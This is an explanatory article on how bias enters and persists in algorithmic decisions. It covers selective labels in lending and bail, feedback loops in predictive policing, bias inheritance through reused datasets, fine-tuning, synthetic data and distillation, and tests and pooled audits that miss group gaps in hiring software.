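A bank sees repayment only for the applicants its loan officers approved. Among people with the same recorded features, the repayment rate of approved applicants matches the rate all applicants would have had with a loan if the officers' decisions depended only on those features and chance. The bank also needs to have approved at least some people with each combination of features. Bail decisions can break both conditions. A judge may be influenced by things in court that nobody records, and New Hampshire can bar people arrested for murder from release before trial, which leaves few or no outcomes for defendants like them.

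*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what researchers can still learn when judges have unrecorded information. In the cases it covers, researchers comparing an algorithm with the judges can narrow the answer only to a range, unless they add assumptions like the two above.

Differences between decision-makers help to fill the gap, because a lenient officer approves some people whom a strict one would refuse and so records outcomes that the strict officer's records lack. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) identifies when these differences are enough to recover a model's true error rate, and finds that recovering it exactly requires very strong assumptions. The 2018 paper on expert consistency suggests using cases in which experts nearly always agree, and treating their shared decision as the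 outcome. This works if the experts agree because they know something, but the model will also learn a prejudice if that is why they agree. Approving a few applicants at random would avoid these assumptions, though the bank would lose money on some of those applicants.

### A loop in lending

The bank's lending can also perpetuate its error. Suppose the bank now has money for 1,000 loans a year and lends to the applicants with the highest scores. All the loans go to group A, and 700 borrowers repay. Adding these to the old records gives A 1,150 repayments on 1,500 loans, or 77%. In later years, A's recorded rate should fall toward 70% but stay slightly above it. Group B's recorded rate stays at exactly 70% because nobody in B gets a loan. The bank therefore keeps lending only to A, although the two groups are equally likely to repay.

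A model's decisions shape the data used to train its successor. This feedback loop corrects some errors and preserves others. A bank that overestimates how likely a group is to repay will lend to that group and discover the mistake, but a bank that underestimates it stops lending and never gets the data that would reveal the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a range of models would accept only one type of applicant, and everyone they accept has the same outcome. Retraining on the accepted applicants then provides no information about anyone else.

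### Patrols that follow the records

In policing, extra records can feed the loop as well as missing ones, since officers find some crimes only because they were sent to the area. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) with an urn of coloured balls. In their model, one officer covers two districts. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in district A and a black ball for every one in district B. Each day, the officer goes to the district whose colour is drawn at random, and the ball is then put back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that district's colour.

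Suppose the districts have equal crime, but the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The next crime to enter the records has a 60% chance of coming from A, so A's expected share afterwards is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected split stays at 60 to 40 however much data the police collect. In any one run, the share fluctuates and then settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urns to show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution determined only by the starting counts. With 60 and 40 balls, it usually lands between 50% and 70%; with 6 and 4, it usually lands between 30% and 90%. If the officer had chosen where to go each day by tossing a coin, the new records would have split about evenly and the total would have approached 50 to 50.

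If every patrol goes to the district with more records, the gap widens. After 100 more recorded crimes, the count is 160 to 40, and A has 80% of the records. After 900 more than at the start, it is 960 to 40, or 96%. PredPol, a commercial program for planning patrols, is closer to this version because it picks out the places with the highest predicted crime.

Even with the random draw, a small real difference in crime eventually sends all patrols to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, although the second has only 52% of the crime. But if the districts start with equal records, the second would typically reach 90% of patrols only after the total number of records had grown more than ten-billion-fold.

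Discarding old records greatly speeds up the drift towards patrolling a single neighbourhood, and PredPol trains on a limited window of recent crime. When Ensign and colleagues gave each ball, which represented a crime record, a 1% chance of removal per round, a simulation of two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, moved towards sending every patrol to one of them within 1,000 days. Based on the researchers' estimates of drug crime, that neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

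### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often they patrol the district. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but 90% of patrols go to A, so officers discover 90 crimes there and 10 in B. Dropping 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B leaves about 9 from each. Weighting each discovered crime in inverse proportion to the amount of patrolling has the same effect without discarding anything. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where officers went.

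A police department could filter the data this way without changing the prediction software. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled near the right split, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it with a lot of noise.

The correction makes the generous assumptions that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go and that residents of both districts report it at its true rate. If officers search more people per visit in one district, the correction does not remove the extra arrests. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their correction might therefore fail. The police also have to keep visiting both districts. If all patrols go to A, the correction discards everything they find there and nothing comes in from B.

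### Oakland on a computer

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the best-known simulation of the problem. Lum and Isaac combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests, however, were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

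That disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, since nobody had measured the actual increase, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already picked.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home, where the survey-based estimates placed drug use. The researchers replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a group that analyses data for human rights work. They said they had chosen drugs because they could compare police records with a survey, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. They added that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the drug-use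 estimates, because even representative records become skewed once patrols add to them.

That last reply holds only if patrols increase recorded crime. They probably do for drug possession, but a patrol car parked outside a row of shops may prevent a burglary that the owner would have reported.

### What happened on the street

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) measured both effects in a US jurisdiction with more than a million residents. The PredPol software gave officers maps of 500-by-500-foot boxes to patrol between calls. In November 2019, the list of crimes used to draw the maps changed. The software kept calculating the old boxes but no longer showed them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that appeared on the officers' maps with similar boxes that did not.

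Putting a box on the map reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%. Most of these crimes were inputs to PredPol, so successful patrols would tend to lower its later predictions for the same place. Reports of gunfire, another input, rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes. Traffic incidents seemed to rise too, but the evidence was weak. Feedback can therefore lower or raise later predictions, depending on whether patrols mainly deter or discover a type of crime.

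A feedback loop that dampens itself can still harm one group more than another. In and around the boxes, arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell, with no matching fall for Black people.

A randomised trial found no such racial difference, but it compared the algorithm with police analysts. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map made by either the algorithm or an analyst. Black, Latino and White people each made up about the same share of arrests whichever map was used. Arrests inside the boxes marked on the map roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol. The result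 suggests that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, who may have been biased themselves. Because the trial switched maps from day to day, it could not show the effect of months of feedback.

The Markup (2021) later obtained more than 7 million real PredPol predictions from 2018 to 2021 and analysed those for 38 cities and counties. The predictions show where the software directed police, but they aren't enough to separate the effect of earlier patrols from that of differences in what residents reported.

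*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. It compared PredPol with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. Both concentrated patrols over time. PredPol found the most crime on average in seven of eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' shares of police. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster, which could make it worse in the long run. On that same measure of police shares, however, a hot-spot method changed fastest in most settings. In some settings the extra officers went to White neighbourhoods, so the Oakland result doesn't carry over to every city.

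*FairSense* (2025) also examines feedback in policing, using synthetic crimes. The field studies support one step in the feedback loop, since Jabri found that patrols change what enters the records. None of them followed a deployed system through repeated retraining to see whether a gap grew, so the evidence for runaway loops in policing still comes from mathematics and simulation.

### Compared with a judge

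The strongest case for using models despite selective labels comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several years of arrests in New York City. They had outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released, so they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them more or less at random.

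Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judges' 90, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the 10 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judges released, without having to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 miss their court dates, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judges at the same release rate.

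To evaluate a policy covering all defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate outcomes for those who were jailed, and they checked how far unrecorded information could change the results. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A policy between those extremes would reduce both. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider, but the researchers also found reductions in other categories, including violent crime. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

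Such large gains are possible because judges release many high-risk people and jail many low-risk ones. Mullainathan, one of the economists on the study, has since described how different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and how one judge's decisions vary from day to day.

The bail study is good evidence that a model trained on selective labels can still predict better than the people whose decisions produced those labels. Rejecting such a model because its data are flawed would leave those people's errors in place. But a model that predicts better than a judge isn't necessarily fair. Where the outcome is a new arrest, the model may partly be predicting police activity, and a comparison based on arrests would count that as accuracy. Judges may also have reasons other than risk for releasing someone, such as a job or young children. Finally, the estimates assume that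 judges follow the algorithm's advice, which they may not do.

Using the algorithm would also make it harder to check. The study worked because lenient judges had released people whom stricter judges would have jailed. If every judge followed the same algorithm, nobody would release the defendants it rated as too risky, so there would be no record of how they behaved after release.

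## How faults pass from one generation of models to the next

In a feedback loop, a model's decisions about people change the records used to train its successor. Faults also spread in other ways, because developers rarely start from nothing. They download datasets that others made, adapt models that others trained, and use existing models to write, label or select training examples. These shortcuts save a lot of money, but they can carry a gap between groups into a system whose builders don't know where it came from.

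### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

A team that reuses a dataset also reuses its selection of people, its labels and its errors. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how heavily researchers rely on the same datasets. They analysed about 26,700 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. This coefficient, normally used to measure income inequality, is 0 here if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For a task with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, it would be 0.60 after a correction for the small number of datasets.

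The median across tasks was also 0.60 by 2020. After allowing for each field's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.11 since 2015, though by less in language research. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses the researchers traced.

Researchers had alternatives to borrowing data from other tasks. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, yet 57.8% of papers used data made for a different one. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their models on data designed for that purpose. The practice continues in at least one field, educational data research, where *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 116 of the 172 open datasets in its sample of papers came from earlier publications.

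Some concentration on a few datasets is useful, because a shared dataset lets researchers compare their methods, and few teams can collect their own medical records or driving logs. Koch and colleagues didn't audit the popular datasets for bias, so their figures show how widely a fault could spread but not how many faults there are.

A faulty dataset can stay in use after its creators withdraw it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined two that were taken down by their creators in 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC, video of people on Duke University's campus. In a 20% sample of the papers citing each dataset or its derivatives, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020. That implies roughly 270 and 365 uses in all such papers that year.

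Most of these uses involved derivatives, such as cropped or relabelled versions. Five datasets containing images from MS-Celeb-1M were still available, and the original was on two file-sharing sites. The creators had also given researchers little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and DukeMTMC's web page simply stopped loading.

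Critics had objected mainly to how the creators collected these images and how others used them. The study therefore shows that data can stay in use after it is withdrawn, but it doesn't trace whether any particular gap between groups passes into later models. A derivative dataset could also add a new gap. Five of the derivatives were "cleaned" versions of MS-Celeb-1M with far fewer photographs, and Peng and colleagues ask whether the cleaning removed more people from some groups than from others.

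They recommend that creators state clearly why they have withdrawn a dataset, and that conferences require researchers to check whether the datasets they use have been withdrawn. Both steps require knowing which data a paper used, but none of the 38 datasets they checked had a permanent identifier, and in 42 of 446 cases they could not work out which dataset a paper meant. If every copy of a withdrawn dataset were deleted, nobody could examine the data behind systems still in use.

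### Starting from someone else's model

A developer can inherit a dataset's faults without downloading it, for example by building a new vision model from one trained on ImageNet. The developer usually keeps most of what the pretrained model has learned and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a new task. Fine-tuning mostly corrects mistakes that the new examples expose. If a model associates kitchens with women and the new pictures include no men in kitchens, fine-tuning does little to weaken that association.

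Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that image models inherit biases in this way, and that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with almost no loss of performance. In the kitchen example, a developer could add pictures of men cooking, but would have to know which association to look for.

Ordinary fine-tuning data can also widen an inherited gap. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) gave a small language model short biographies and asked it to choose between two similar professions, such as nurse and physician. They combined the true positive rate gaps between men and women in 28 professions into one score, where higher means a larger gap. The pretrained model scored 10.32 before fine-tuning and 13.18 after fine-tuning on about 28,000 biographies written by people.

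Licences do little to stop a dataset's faults from spreading to new models. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on it, and 18 of them permitted commercial use.

### When synthetic data widen a gap

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which consists of examples generated by another model. Whether a bias grows depends partly on how that other model selects words. Suppose 80% of the nurses in human-written biographies are women, and a model has learned this proportion exactly. If it samples words according to the probabilities it learned, about 80% of the nurses in the biographies it generates will be women, and a model trained on those biographies will learn the same proportion.

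But developers often make a model favour its most likely words, because the text then contains fewer oddities. One such setting squares the odds. The original odds of 4 to 1 that a nurse is a woman become 16 to 1, so women make up 94% of the nurses in the synthetic biographies. If the next model is trained only on these biographies and uses the same setting, the figure rises to 99.6%.

Adding human-written text limits the drift. If half of every training set consists of the original biographies, the share of women in it levels off at about 89%. The developer could also reverse the drift by requesting equal numbers of men and women. *Data Feedback Loops* supports the first part of this account, finding that the growth of a bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

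Small groups can also disappear from the data even when a model samples faithfully. If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a new dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. A model trained only on a dataset without them cannot bring them back. The gradual loss of rare cases over generations is part of what researchers call model collapse.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) produced this effect with image generators, each trained on pictures made by the one before it. In a series that began with celebrity faces, one of the two gender groups eventually disappeared. In another experiment, the researchers coloured handwritten digits to create two artificial groups. Both groups survived, but the pictures converged on something like an 8, so one class of digits took over. The collapse was much slower when half of the training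 data were real.

These generators deteriorated so quickly that within five generations their synthetic faces were useless for training a classifier. A developer would probably have stopped before then. The experiment shows that a group can vanish, but it is weak evidence of how fast this would happen with current models.

### Five rounds of biographies

Proskurina and colleagues tested the same process on text. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B to generate biographies, trained it on them and repeated the cycle five times. They prompted it with either the opening words of a human-written biography to complete or three human-written examples to imitate. In some runs, each round continued from the previous round's model. In others, each round restarted from the model trained on human text, and only the synthetic biographies came from the previous round. The table gives the gap score after each round.

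| Round | Continued model, completing openings | Continued model, imitating examples | Restarted model, completing openings | Restarted model, imitating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |

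The gap grew in all four settings in the first round, while scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than two points or not at all. A developer who checked only general quality could therefore miss the change. The added bias mostly followed existing stereotypes, with the model becoming relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

In the second column, the gap later narrowed almost to its starting size, but the model was getting worse overall. Its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its general knowledge score was no better than guessing.

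Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting from the human-trained model weakens the effect. The table supports this when the model completed openings, but the restarted version ended with the larger gap when it imitated examples. Scores also jump by several points between rounds, so small differences may be noise. The experiment used one small model and one kind of text, and larger models may behave differently.

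In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it to write biographies with various kinds of gender bias, then mixed these with real ones so that synthetic text made up 5% to 50% of the training data. At every proportion, the model became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. The salaries it recommended rose for both sexes, but more for men.

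Because most of the prompts asked for bias, these results don't show how much bias would arise by accident. The researchers also tried a neutral prompt that didn't mention gender, and it produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. They attribute this to the lack of any attempt to balance men and women in the generated text.

When synthetic text with cultural biases made up 10% or 20% of the training data, the model generally got better at tasks such as detecting hate speech, but got worse at tasks more closely tied to the bias, such as detecting misogyny. Over repeated rounds of training, the harm grew and eventually reached the majority groups too.

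### Making a gap shrink

Synthetic data can also reduce a bias if developers control what the generator produces. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes generators that learn from unfair data under constraints and produce data meeting a chosen definition of fairness. Such a constraint covers only what it specifies, so a generator required to describe equal numbers of male and female surgeons could still give the men more senior posts.

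Wyllie and colleagues tried a simpler method. For each step of training, they sampled up to a third more examples than they needed and chose a set with more equal numbers from each combination of group and label. In chains of classifiers, this reduced the gaps on three of their four image datasets. It failed on FairFace, a collection of faces from seven racial groups, because the generator produced too few adequate faces of people who weren't White to choose from.

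Li and colleagues tested three other remedies: adding a warning that the text might be biased, hiding words that reveal a person's group, and penalising the model when its synthetic text differed from real text. Each worked in only some settings. Better evidence supports keeping human-written data in every round, but this only slows the growth of a bias and doesn't remove biases already in the human data.

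### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", usually because the student is cheaper to run. The student often learns the probability the teacher assigns to each possible answer, not only which answer is most probable. Suppose a teacher is given two biographies that differ only in the person's sex, and assigns "nurse" a probability of 70% for the woman and 55% for the man. "Nurse" is the most probable answer for both, but the student also learns the 15-point difference.

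A student model can be more biased than its teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the examples used for distillation cover only part of the teacher's behaviour, and that a small model may keep the most common patterns at the expense of rare ones. If a teacher treats a dialect correctly but few of the examples contain it, the student may not learn to do the same.

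Repairing the teacher may therefore not be enough. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of reducing a model's reliance on misleading correlations, such as guessing a person's job from their sex. Distillation didn't consistently preserve the improvement, and many students relied on such correlations more than their teachers did. The improvement carried over best when the two models were similar in size, a drawback when the goal is a much smaller model. Adding more varied training data, distilling repeatedly and starting the student from the teacher's weights all helped.

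Repairing a student afterwards is harder because developers often don't release the examples it learned from. Shubham and colleagues used other text instead to keep the student's general abilities stable while they changed its behaviour. In one set of tests, scores for ethical judgement improved by 5% to 9%, and the model's ability to predict text worsened by at most 1.6%. They didn't test whether the method narrows gaps between groups.

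### Labels and filters from earlier models

Developers can also use a model to label examples that people wrote or photographed. A new model trained on those labels then learns the first model's mistakes as if they were correct answers. Wyllie and colleagues built chains of classifiers in which each learned from its predecessor's labels. After 40 generations, accuracy on two datasets of coloured digits had dropped by 10% to 15%. On one of the datasets, the gap in error rates between groups had grown by about 20 percentage points.

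Yet each new classifier looked almost perfect when the researchers tested it against its predecessor's labels. Suppose every model finds 99% of the positive cases its predecessor found in group A and 97% in group B, and never recovers a missed one. Each test shows a gap of only two percentage points between the groups. But after ten generations, the model finds 90% of the original positive cases in A and 74% in B. To detect these accumulated losses, developers need labels that did not come from earlier models in the series.

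When developers use a model to filter training data, its biases affect which examples later models are trained on. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, male faces outnumbered female faces by 42% before filtering with CLIP and by 64% afterward. If a new filter trained on the remaining pictures had the same bias, filtering them again would raise the figure to about 89%. Developers could detect the problem by comparing each group's share before and after filtering, while the discarded pictures are still available.

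### Why known faults stay

Many of these faults are well known, but the people who could repair them often have little reason to. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States who worked in high-stakes fields such as health and lending. Ninety-two per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes further problems later. These cascades often went unnoticed for a long time. The researchers blame working practices that undervalue data quality. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and the study covered data problems of all kinds, not only those that affect one group more than another.

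To repair a dataset, someone has to recruit annotators, relabel thousands of examples and answer questions for years afterwards, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their work was already undervalued, and that expecting them to maintain datasets could discourage that work further.

Changing a dataset also makes old results harder to compare with new ones. If an older model scored 93% on the faulty version and a new one scores 91% on the repaired version, researchers must run the older model on the repaired version to tell which is better. Koch and colleagues note that researchers also gain credibility by competing on a dataset that others recognise, even when another would suit the problem better. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of the Boston house prices dataset, which remains public so that researchers can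 reproduce earlier work and study its social bias, although they are discouraged from using it for anything else.

Many fairness researchers also still test their methods on old datasets. Two examples are Adult, a set of US census records from 1994 used to predict who earns more than $50,000, and German Credit, which describes 1,000 bank customers from the 1970s. Chen and colleagues used Adult in 2018, as did Ceccon and colleagues in 2025. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the usual description of German Credit contains serious coding errors. The same code covers women who are or have been married and single men, so researchers can't reliably use the data to compare the sexes.

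Paullada and colleagues describe a similar case outside fairness research. Researchers have used a dataset about diabetes among the Pima, an Indigenous people in the United States, thousands of times as a simple classification exercise. Researchers' choice of topics may also slow repairs. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that they concentrated on adjusting the outputs of finished models. Fewer looked at early stages of development or the causes of bias, and the studies seldom involved companies.

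It is often unclear who should fix a fault. The creator of the original dataset may have taken it down, the person who made a cropped version may no longer work on it, and a company using a pretrained model may never have had the data. Peng and colleagues suggest separating responsibility from blame, so that whoever is in a good position to prevent harm should act, even if someone else caused the problem.

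### Not knowing who is in which group

Finding a gap usually requires knowing which group each person belongs to. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) points out that dataset creators may lack this information because of privacy and data protection. People can have good reasons to withhold it, since a leak revealing their religion or sexuality could endanger them.

Researchers sometimes guess which group people belong to, as Coots and colleagues did when they estimated borrowers' race and sex largely from names. Wrong guesses can hide part of a gap. Suppose a model finds 80% of positive cases in group A and 70% in an equally large group B, and the guesses are wrong for a random 20% of people in each. The people guessed to be in A are 80% A and 20% B, so the model finds 78% of their positive cases. It finds 72% for those guessed to be in B. The true gap of 10 points appears to be only 6.

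Developers can measure a gap without recording group membership for the whole training set. If 500 actual positives from each group were willing to state their membership, developers could estimate this 10-point gap to within about 5 points. The estimate could still be wrong if the people who agreed to answer differed from those who refused.

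## Why testing misses the bias

Developers normally test a model before releasing it, but they miss many large gaps between groups because the test data have the same faults as the training data or because they look only at an average. Sometimes nobody recorded who belongs to which group, or the test measures something other than bias.

### Test data with the same faults

*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that a test set split off at random from the training data is likely to have similar biases. Such a test shows how well the model would do on more data of the same kind, which may not represent the people the model will serve.

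A group that is scarce in the training data will be scarce in the test data too. If a bank holds back 300 applicants for testing and 5% of them belong to group B, it tests the model on 15 people from B. If eight of those would repay, each one the model wrongly refuses lowers the group's true positive rate by 12.5 percentage points. With so few people, the bank can't tell a serious gap between groups from chance variation.

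Faulty labels can make the better of two models look worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in group B have a disease, but doctors diagnosed only 60 of them. One model flags exactly those 60, and another flags exactly the 100 who have it. Measured against the diagnosis records, the first model is 100% accurate and the second is 96% accurate, because the 40 undiagnosed patients count as false alarms. A developer who trusts the records will release the model that misses 40% of the group's sick patients.

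*ABCFair* (2024), which compares methods for making models fairer, found a similar reversal in school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the biased labels but more accurate when tested against the unbiased ones. The methods that had seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy did worse on the unbiased labels.

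A measured gap can even shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the reference outlines used to train and test models that outline part of a picture. On photographs of celebrities with corruption at 50%, the gap between groups was 5.5 points when measured against correct outlines and 11.4 against the corrupted ones. At 75%, the true gap rose to 17.0 points, but the measured gap fell to 10.0. A developer trying to close the measured gap could therefore widen the true one. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports that flawed labels also distorted the measured gaps between age groups in a medical imaging model, a problem it calls a "biased ruler".

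*Whence Is A Model Fair?* suggests also testing on members of different groups who are otherwise similar. This matching can correct for differences in who is in each group, but it doesn't correct the labels.

### What an average hides

Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for two kinds of job, and each group sends 1,000 applications for each kind.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
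|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80% | 50% | 0.63, against B |
| Finance jobs | 20% | 50% | 0.40, against A |
| All jobs together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The pooled figures are equal, yet both kinds of job fall well below the 0.8 warning level, in opposite directions.

Pooling results across jobs can also produce a gap that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose the software selects 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants in both groups. If three quarters of A's applications are for warehouse jobs and the rest are for finance, while only a quarter of B's are for warehouse jobs, the pooled selection rates are 65% for A and 35% for B. The impact ratio is then 0.54, although both groups are selected at the same rate in each job.

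Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses a similar warehouse and finance example to explain the first large study of hiring algorithms in real use.

### Four million job applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. A model scored how they played, and the software recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. About 42% of applications did not get a recommendation, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

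Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which does not indicate adverse impact, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

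| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact against them, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If Black applicants had been recommended for those positions as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of these applications would have passed, or about 29 in every 100. The shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320 applications. Grouping the positions by occupation again hid nearly all of this, because a group's ratio for the whole occupation fell below 0.8 only in architecture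 and engineering.

The figures were higher when the researchers looked at race and sex together. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.4%. Some of that increase may come from the calculation itself, because dividing people into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, and every other group is compared with that rate.

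The way pymetrics trained its models suggests how such gaps could arise. For each position, the employer chose at least 50 people already in that role as positive examples. The negative examples were random profiles from the vendor's database. Resemblance to current staff was therefore a proxy for job performance. If a bank's traders are mostly White men from a few universities, the model may learn how those men play the games, including habits that have nothing to do with trading. The games include no questions about race, but different groups may still play them differently.

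The vendor, pymetrics, tries to remove bias from each model before release. In an earlier study that it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how the company developed its models, so they don't know why gaps appeared anyway. One plausible reason is that such a constraint is only sure to hold for the people the developer checks it on. A model might recommend 60% of one group and 54% of another in a reference sample, a ratio of 0.90. Among the applicants for one job, it might recommend 70% and 50%, a ratio of 0.71. Only a check on each position's applicants would reveal this, so a mandatory audit that pooled the vendor's data would miss it.

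These gaps don't prove that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well. The results may also not apply to vendors that use résumés instead of games to screen applicants.

### When nobody recorded the group

Nearly 60% of the applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. Missing data makes a gap in recommendation rates harder to detect. Suppose 75 Black and 750 White people apply for a position, and the software recommends 40% of the Black applicants and 58% of the White ones. The impact ratio is 0.69, and the difference is clearly significant. If only 40% of each group have their race on record, the test covers 30 Black and 300 White applicants. The ratio is still 0.69, but the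 difference now falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the test doesn't flag the position.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total harm, because they couldn't count people of unknown race and couldn't test positions with too few recorded answers. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since employers that collect data on race may differ from those that don't.

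### One algorithm, many employers

Testing every position for bias can still miss harm that builds up as someone applies for one job after another. Applicants could take the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, so the same results carried over from one application to the next. Also, 42 of the models served more than one employer. Critics call this shared dependence algorithmic monoculture and worry that it shuts the same people out everywhere.

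Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average 42% chance of rejection, about 3% would have got none. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. When Bommasani and colleagues accounted for each position's own rejection rate, they still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications.

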